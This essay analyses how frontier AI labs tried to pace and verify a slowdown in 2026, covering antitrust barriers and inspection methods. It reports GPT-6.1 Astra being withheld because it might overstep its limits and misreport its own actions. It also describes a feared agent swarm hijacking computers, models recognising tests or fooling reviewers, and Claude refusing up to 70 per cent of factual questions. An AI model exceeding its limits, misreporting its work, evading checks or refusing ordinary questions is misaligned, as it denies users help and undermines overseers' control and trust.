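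The objection is that every lab can believe it is the responsible one. If Anthropic won't commit itself because OpenAI might press on, and OpenAI may loosen its rules because of someone else's careless release, each has a respectable reason for doing less. Even two sincere labs could deadlock if both followed Anthropic's rule about careful rivals. Each would be bound only after it had strong evidence of the other's care, so one would have to demonstrate its safety first without knowing whether the other would follow. Anthropic says it intends to provide such demonstrations.

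### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Amodei wrote in June that the model had shown frontier models "pose very real risks to cybersecurity".

Rivals could easily confirm that the model wasn't on general sale, but not the reason. A company short of computing power might also limit access to an expensive model. A restricted release with a long system card publicizes the company's lead along with the model's dangers, so the announcement could have spurred rivals to try to catch up, like the warnings in Ding's model.

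OpenAI's documented reaction was commercial. Just after the announcement, it sent investors a memo about its advantage in computing, and roughly two weeks later, on 23 April, it launched GPT-5.5 Pro. The model must have been well advanced by the time of the announcement, so the launch date is weak evidence of whether Mythos hastened its release. Anthropic continued to develop stronger models despite the restriction, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June.

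### The September essay and the week after it

OpenAI paused some work in August, and other changes of pace followed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary measures were a good first step, but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic said some of its senior leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination.

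On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for labs to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable and no better behaved, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

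The second reason is unusual because news about a rival encouraged restraint. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to them, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic instead of treating the attack as OpenAI's failure. Like the failed drug trials that Krieger studied, an accident at a rival can discredit a shared method without suggesting that the rival has pulled ahead.

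Amodei proposed three steps: labs give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei did not say that Anthropic was ahead. He argued that coordinated pacing would gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

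Musk and Altman replied within hours. Musk's full reply was "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*).

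Musk gave up nothing by agreeing and committed himself to nothing. Altman's agreement was better evidence, because it copied a specific promise that outsiders could later see him keep or break, and because evaluators with free access to a company learn its secrets. But evaluators only check restraint, and neither man promised to delay a particular model or to slow training by a stated amount, so rivals had little to match yet.

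The appeal became harder to trust a week later, when Reuters reported, citing three people, that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, already accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with 8 per cent for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, users had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

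OpenAI could suspect that Amodei wanted a slowdown because Anthropic was losing ground, since he had called for one nine days after a rival's successful launch. A lab that is falling behind gains if everyone slows down, whether or not it is worried about safety. The market figures don't fully support that suspicion. Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion by the end of July, compared with over $40 billion for OpenAI, and some investors didn't see Astra as a major threat to Anthropic. One of Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic was assessing the new model's safety as part of the decision.

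Releasing a finished model also doesn't necessarily contradict the essay, which was about how fast labs improve their models. Anthropic released stronger models that autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 and then Fable 5.2. It declined to comment on the Reuters report, and nothing public shows whether it chose either launch date with OpenAI in mind. But a rival trying to judge whether Anthropic would really slow down had received two conflicting signals within a week, and the leaked one was arguably harder to dismiss because Anthropic hadn't chosen to publish it.

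### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within its limits and report its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). AFP reported in *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the news came a day before the company's annual developer conference.

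The explanation is more believable than a general promise of caution because it was embarrassing. A company that wanted only to look responsible could have given a more flattering reason than a model that might disobey and then misreport what it had done. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) placed the decision in the context of the industry's wider push to slow down, but OpenAI cited its own model's behaviour, a reason that would have applied even if Amodei had never written his essay.

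The decision did little harm to OpenAI's public position. Another model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, was within a point of the leaders on Epoch AI's index in October. By 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic didn't hold anything back in response, and launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

Rivals could see that OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-6.1 Astra, but they couldn't see whether its engineers were using it. If the engineers found it as useful as they had found the previous Astra before its launch, withholding it protected the public from a faulty product while OpenAI still benefited from it internally and possibly ran the risks of an agent that ignored its limits.

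### Anthropic's six-week delay

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) lists several steps that Anthropic had taken alone. One was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the stored numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

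Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

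Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a few months means three, Anthropic was offering to give up half of a typical lead. On Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress equals about 1.6 points at the long-run rate and about 3 at the faster rate between June and November. Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI there at the time, and Amodei didn't claim it was ahead.

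Measured by its effect on dangerous capabilities, the delay looks much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled several ways of slowing down, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives these median results:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days |
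| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Postpones full automation of AI research by about 2 weeks, and of nearly all office work by about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposed for a law | Postpones the same milestones by about 2 months and by 3½ to 5 months |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. The waiting periods have larger effects partly because the model assumes that Anthropic would keep to the 14 days throughout the period of fastest progress, and that the law would apply to every improvement from January 2027. All the estimates are very uncertain, but the gap between six weeks and three days makes sense because Anthropic continued its research while the run waited. Its staff could go on finding better methods, and presumably use them when the run started.

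Amodei and Lifland were measuring different things. A six-week delay may matter a good deal to a company that could lose customers or its place at the front, but have very little effect on the date at which AI becomes dangerous. A sacrifice can show that a lab is serious even if it is too small to make the world much safer. For a rival wondering whether Anthropic would ever stop, that evidence of seriousness is more useful than the gain in safety.

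### Whether rivals could check, and whether they followed

StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and readers immediately asked whether it was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of development, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a deception after such a public statement. Anthropic had also been a listed company for less than two weeks, and investors could have sued over a false statement about its plans.

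Rivals couldn't directly verify the delay, because satellite images don't show what a lab's chips are doing and nobody outside the lab had seen the original schedule. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators, who might be able to confirm it. Rivals also learned of the delay late. Pretraining had been due to start in November, so up to four weeks of the delay had passed by the last day of the month. During that time the lab had let competitors go on assuming that it was working at full speed, even though it wanted its restraint to be known.

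The pause in general releases is much easier to check, since anyone can see whether Anthropic starts selling a new frontier model. But it doesn't stop Anthropic from building one. The restraint that rivals could verify in 2026 mostly kept products off the market. Rivals couldn't observe the measures that might slow a lab's progress. Withholding products also lengthens the detection lag, which can make secret cheating worthwhile in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model.

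No rival appears to have announced a matching delay in the first five days, but it is too early to conclude that none will. Anthropic didn't make its delay conditional on what rivals did, so it gave them no deadline to meet and no clear threat to resume if they continued.

Whether it made sense to act alone depends on how likely the delay was to lose Anthropic its lead. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposed that Anthropic thinks AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60 per cent if anyone else does. Stopping outright would then lower the chance of a good outcome, because someone else would build it. But if a short delay for extra security and alignment work raised Anthropic's own odds from 80 to 82 per cent, it would be worthwhile as long as it had less than about a 9 per cent chance of handing the lead to a rival. To estimate that chance,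 Anthropic would have to know how close its rivals' unreleased models were, and it can't see them. OpenAI could make the same calculation, assuming that AI is more likely to go well if OpenAI builds it.

Lifland would go much further. The AI Futures Project wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then a determined effort to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

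### Copying a rival's good habits

Amodei hopes that restraint will spread by example, in what he calls a race to the top. He says he encourages this partly by asking people who joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals learn from rejected job offers that caution helps attract talent, which gives them a selfish reason to copy it.

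Altman's promise about evaluators fits this account, since he made it within hours of Anthropic's. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first Claude by roughly six months. Rivals didn't know about the delay when it happened, so it couldn't set such an example.

Amodei admits that a company sets a stronger example when it is in the lead, but that its lead also speeds up everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off. Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place, so Anthropic doesn't need to be at the front to do it, and Mowshowitz considers even its best practices badly inadequate for the systems it is trying to build. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting effect but doubts that the information is always accurate. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a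 safety practice because they think they should. The company they turned down would then overestimate how much recruits care about the practice, and this false belief about a rival's appeal would make it more careful.

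## Sharing information and verifying restraint

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). But Anthropic currently has no way to find out whether its rivals have slowed down or paused. Labs already share some information with each other and with outside evaluators, but rivals mostly receive information about threats or finished models.

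### What labs already share

Labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members, but Musk's SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three labs were using the Forum to help each other detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers.

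The labs haven't said exactly what they exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's list of useful items, including details of suspicious accounts, the origin of their traffic, and prompts scrambled so that two labs can recognise the same question without reading it. Such information would tell a lab who was copying its rivals' models, but very little about the rivals' own progress or plans. The exchange is also limited. Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that antitrust (competition) law had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed stopping it.

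In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each relaxed some of its safeguards so they wouldn't block the other's tests, and both published their results that August. In one OpenAI test of how often models invent facts, Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes. Each lab learned how its rival's models behaved with fewer filters, which ordinary customers couldn't have found out. But the models had already been released, so the tests didn't reveal how far either lab's internal models were ahead of its public ones.

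Outside evaluators can learn more about a lab's models than its competitors can. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary government review of new models up to 30 days before release, so officials can learn what a model can do, and roughly when it will launch, before competitors do. METR has had access to labs' internal models. Neither the government nor METR passes such details to rivals, though evaluators do publish some comparisons. Just Security reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that closed models led downloadable ones in cyber abilities by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Developers of downloadable models can learn from such a figure that they are catching up, but it doesn't describe any lab's unreleased model.

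| Arrangement | Information shared | Who receives it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum exchange on distillation | Signs of attempts to copy models | Participating labs | Threats |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Behaviour of released models with fewer filters | The other lab, then the public | Some capability and safety behaviour, no plans |
| US government review | Models shortly before release | Officials | Capability and an approaching launch |
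| Independent evaluators | Internal models and private company information | The evaluator, then the public in edited form | Capability and some plans, mostly to the evaluator |

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds automatically, whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements between competitors to limit output are usually among those condemned automatically, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement not to develop or sell products.

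Exchanging release plans in private is also legally risky. If two labs know each other's launch dates, each can delay its own launch without fearing that the other will get ahead, and customers wait longer for better models. A court could treat the exchange as evidence that the labs had agreed to delay their launches.

Labs can't count on safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal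 government doesn't.

European Union law creates a similar problem. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements and less formal coordination that restrict competition, including by limiting technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The article allows agreements that improve products or technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary. A narrow safety agreement might qualify, though labs would have to show that consumers gained from waiting.

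A neutral third party reduces the legal risk without removing it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that a lab pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other labs would then hear about the failure and pause work on similar models until they had met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions of this plan. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If the labs sign a pact with each other, a court may condemn it automatically. The plan is easier to defend if each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, but one lab's failed test would still restrict another lab's output. The commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause work would also help prove that an agreement exists. In Europe the auditor could be liable too, since the EU's highest court upheld penalties in 2015 against a consultancy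 that had organised meetings for a cartel.

Even public statements can lead to a lawsuit. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a lab slowing down on its own. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives labs a reason to say less about their willingness to slow down, which each lab needs to know about its rivals before it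 can safely stop.

### Proposed exemptions

The most detailed proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. Companies could also agree to delay developing or releasing AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the planned delay, but they would not need its approval.

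If someone sued, the companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce those risks. The government could still ask a court to block a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall. The notice would stay confidential, so a lab outside the agreement might see only that two rivals had stopped making announcements.

The announcement *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage and quotes Google supporting it. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill while it was being negotiated.

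Several officials and critics distrust the labs' motives. The Trump administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

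Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted the government to explain what it would allow. One said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 it asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, responded by asking for clear protection for joint safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more legal room for such work than the debate suggests.

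Just Security's article, whose authors advised on the Schiff–Banks bill, argues that official advice on a particular plan often takes months and wouldn't stop private lawsuits. Consumers brought the September suit, which supports the second objection. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require labs to stop at set danger levels, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he also considers it the least likely in the near term.

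### What inspectors would have to check

Even if a pause were lawful, someone would have to verify that labs were complying, and the tools for doing that are incomplete. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build what a slowdown would need (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The labs would first have to agree on what counts as a pause. A lab that stops large training runs can still improve its data and methods, as Anthropic could during its six-week delay. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) therefore argues that an international halt would have to restrict some research as well as computing power, and lists 28 ways to check or encourage compliance. The ones below seem the most useful for a pause between labs.

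| Method | What it could confirm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing records | No large training run took place on declared chips | The lab may have chips it hasn't declared |
| Inspections at short notice | The records match the machines and files | Inspectors have to know where to look |
| Resident auditors | Daily work fits the agreement | They may see valuable secrets |
| Automated review of code and training | The lab isn't using new methods | Someone may fool the reviewing AI or keep code from it |
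| Signed staff statements and whistleblowers | Employees know of no hidden project | Determined cheats can lie or keep the project to a few people |
| Tests of the lab's models | Abilities haven't improved unexpectedly | The lab has to hand over the model, and models may recognise a test |

Several of these methods have precedents. Regulators have kept resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, though none has yet done so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

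Small experiments are the hardest to monitor. Scher cites an estimate that developing about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. A single server can hold that many, while the Abilene data centre has the equivalent of about a million. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a lab eventually has to test its ideas on bigger clusters, where inspectors are more likely to notice.

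Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. If AI systems become able to do most AI research, a hidden project will need chips but few people who might report it. Companies would probably find it harder than governments to hide such a project, because they depend on suppliers and employees whom their own country's courts can question.

An evaluator with access to Anthropic's computing records could have confirmed that its postponed training run had not started. The evaluator would have had to review Anthropic's research to tell whether the company was using the six weeks to prepare a stronger run.

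### How quickly a cheat could catch up

Inspections prevent cheating only if they reveal it soon enough for the other side to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause their AI programmes when the follower is six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes, it can advance through its own research or by absorbing what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. In the main example, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. The follower takes 12 months to catch up because it has less left to absorb as the gap narrows and its own research is slow.

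Now suppose the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research. Gan assumes that this computing power grows fast enough to double the speed of research every year, apart from any help from better AI models. The follower then catches up in

12 × log₂(1 + 1 − 2^(−6/12)) = 12 × log₂(1.293) = 4.4 months.

The leader took six months to make the same progress because it had less computing power at the time.

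To work out how much monitoring would deter cheating, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 3.2 if it cheats without its rival finding out in time. If the rival does find out in time, it resumes development too, and the cheat gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1) = 32 per cent.

If inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they discover it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32 per cent when *m* = 0.383/*w*, so halving the catch-up time *w* doubles the required discovery rate.

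| | Main example | Follower with the leader's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up time at the start of the pause | 12.0 months | 4.4 months |
| Catch-up time after one year | 8.6 months | 2.4 months |
| Catch-up time after two years | 5.7 months | 1.2 months |
| Discovery rate needed at the start, per month | 0.032 | 0.086 |
| Average time to discovery at that rate | 31 months | 12 months |
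| How long the agreement can last | 18.9 months | It can't start |

The second follower needs 2.7 times as much monitoring (12.0 ÷ 4.4). With Gan's costs, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056, because more monitoring would cost a country more than it gained from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause, but by the same formula it would last only about five months.

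Agreements in this model can last only for a limited time because both countries keep adding chips while they pause. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same, but the later a country cheats, the faster it can close that gap. Gan finds that an agreement can last longer if it also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, which extends the agreement in the main example from 18.9 to 25.5 months. The required level of monitoring makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

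### What carries over to labs

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact months mean little for real labs, but the effect of similarity is more useful. In the main example, the follower's own research amounts to what it could do with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so those labs are much more like the second column.

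They are also less than six months apart. In October, Google trailed the leaders on Epoch AI's index by about two and a half months. For labs with equal computing power, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 2.2 months, which would require 5.5 times as much monitoring as the main example. Rivals would have to learn of a broken pause within weeks, and Anthropic announced its own delay up to four weeks after it began.

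If two labs are exactly level, one that cheats takes the lead immediately, but it may still gain little from it if a small lead isn't worth much. By Gan's figures, level rivals can start a pause only if building a decisive lead would take at least about seven months of secret work. If it would take 12 months, the pause can last about a year.

Labs have one advantage over countries in that a court can fine a company that breaks a contract. Suppose a fine lowers a cheat's payoff from 1 to −1 when its rival finds out in time. A 17 per cent chance of discovery is then enough to deter cheating, and the monitoring needed for the second follower falls from 0.086 to 0.041, which is low enough for an agreement. But courts generally won't enforce a contract that competition law forbids, so competition law also makes verification harder.

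The model has only two players and assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms. A pause among American labs would have to hold while Chinese developers outside it made progress, and a false report of a violation could end it even if every lab had complied.

### The costs of being open

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's problem, which for a lab means that inspectors could expose its training methods. Scher suggests automated reviews that report only whether a lab has broken the rules, though someone would still have to check that the reviews covered everything. Scher also warns that tools for monitoring researchers could help governments suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

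The main risk for customers is collusion. Labs that can verify each other's delays could also use delays to avoid competing, and smaller developers outside the arrangement might have to accept limits that suit the leading labs. The Schiff–Banks bill would not protect exchanges of information about prices or costs, but a delay can harm customers even if the labs never discuss prices.

Shared information can also give rivals a clearer target. In Alaga and Schuett's plan, when a lab reports that its model has failed a test for dangerous capabilities, competitors also learn that the lab has reached a new level of ability. Ding's model suggests that such a hint can lead rivals to try to catch up. A binding requirement to pause similar work would prevent this among members, but a lab outside the plan could still speed up if it heard the news.

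An auditor could limit all three drawbacks by telling rivals only whether each lab had kept to the agreed limit. That would be enough for a simple pause, but some existing policies require more information. Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead, for example, depends on evidence that an auditor could supply only by examining rivals' unreleased models and plans. If the auditor reported that a competitor was close, Anthropic would learn that it was in a tight race and would be free of that duty.
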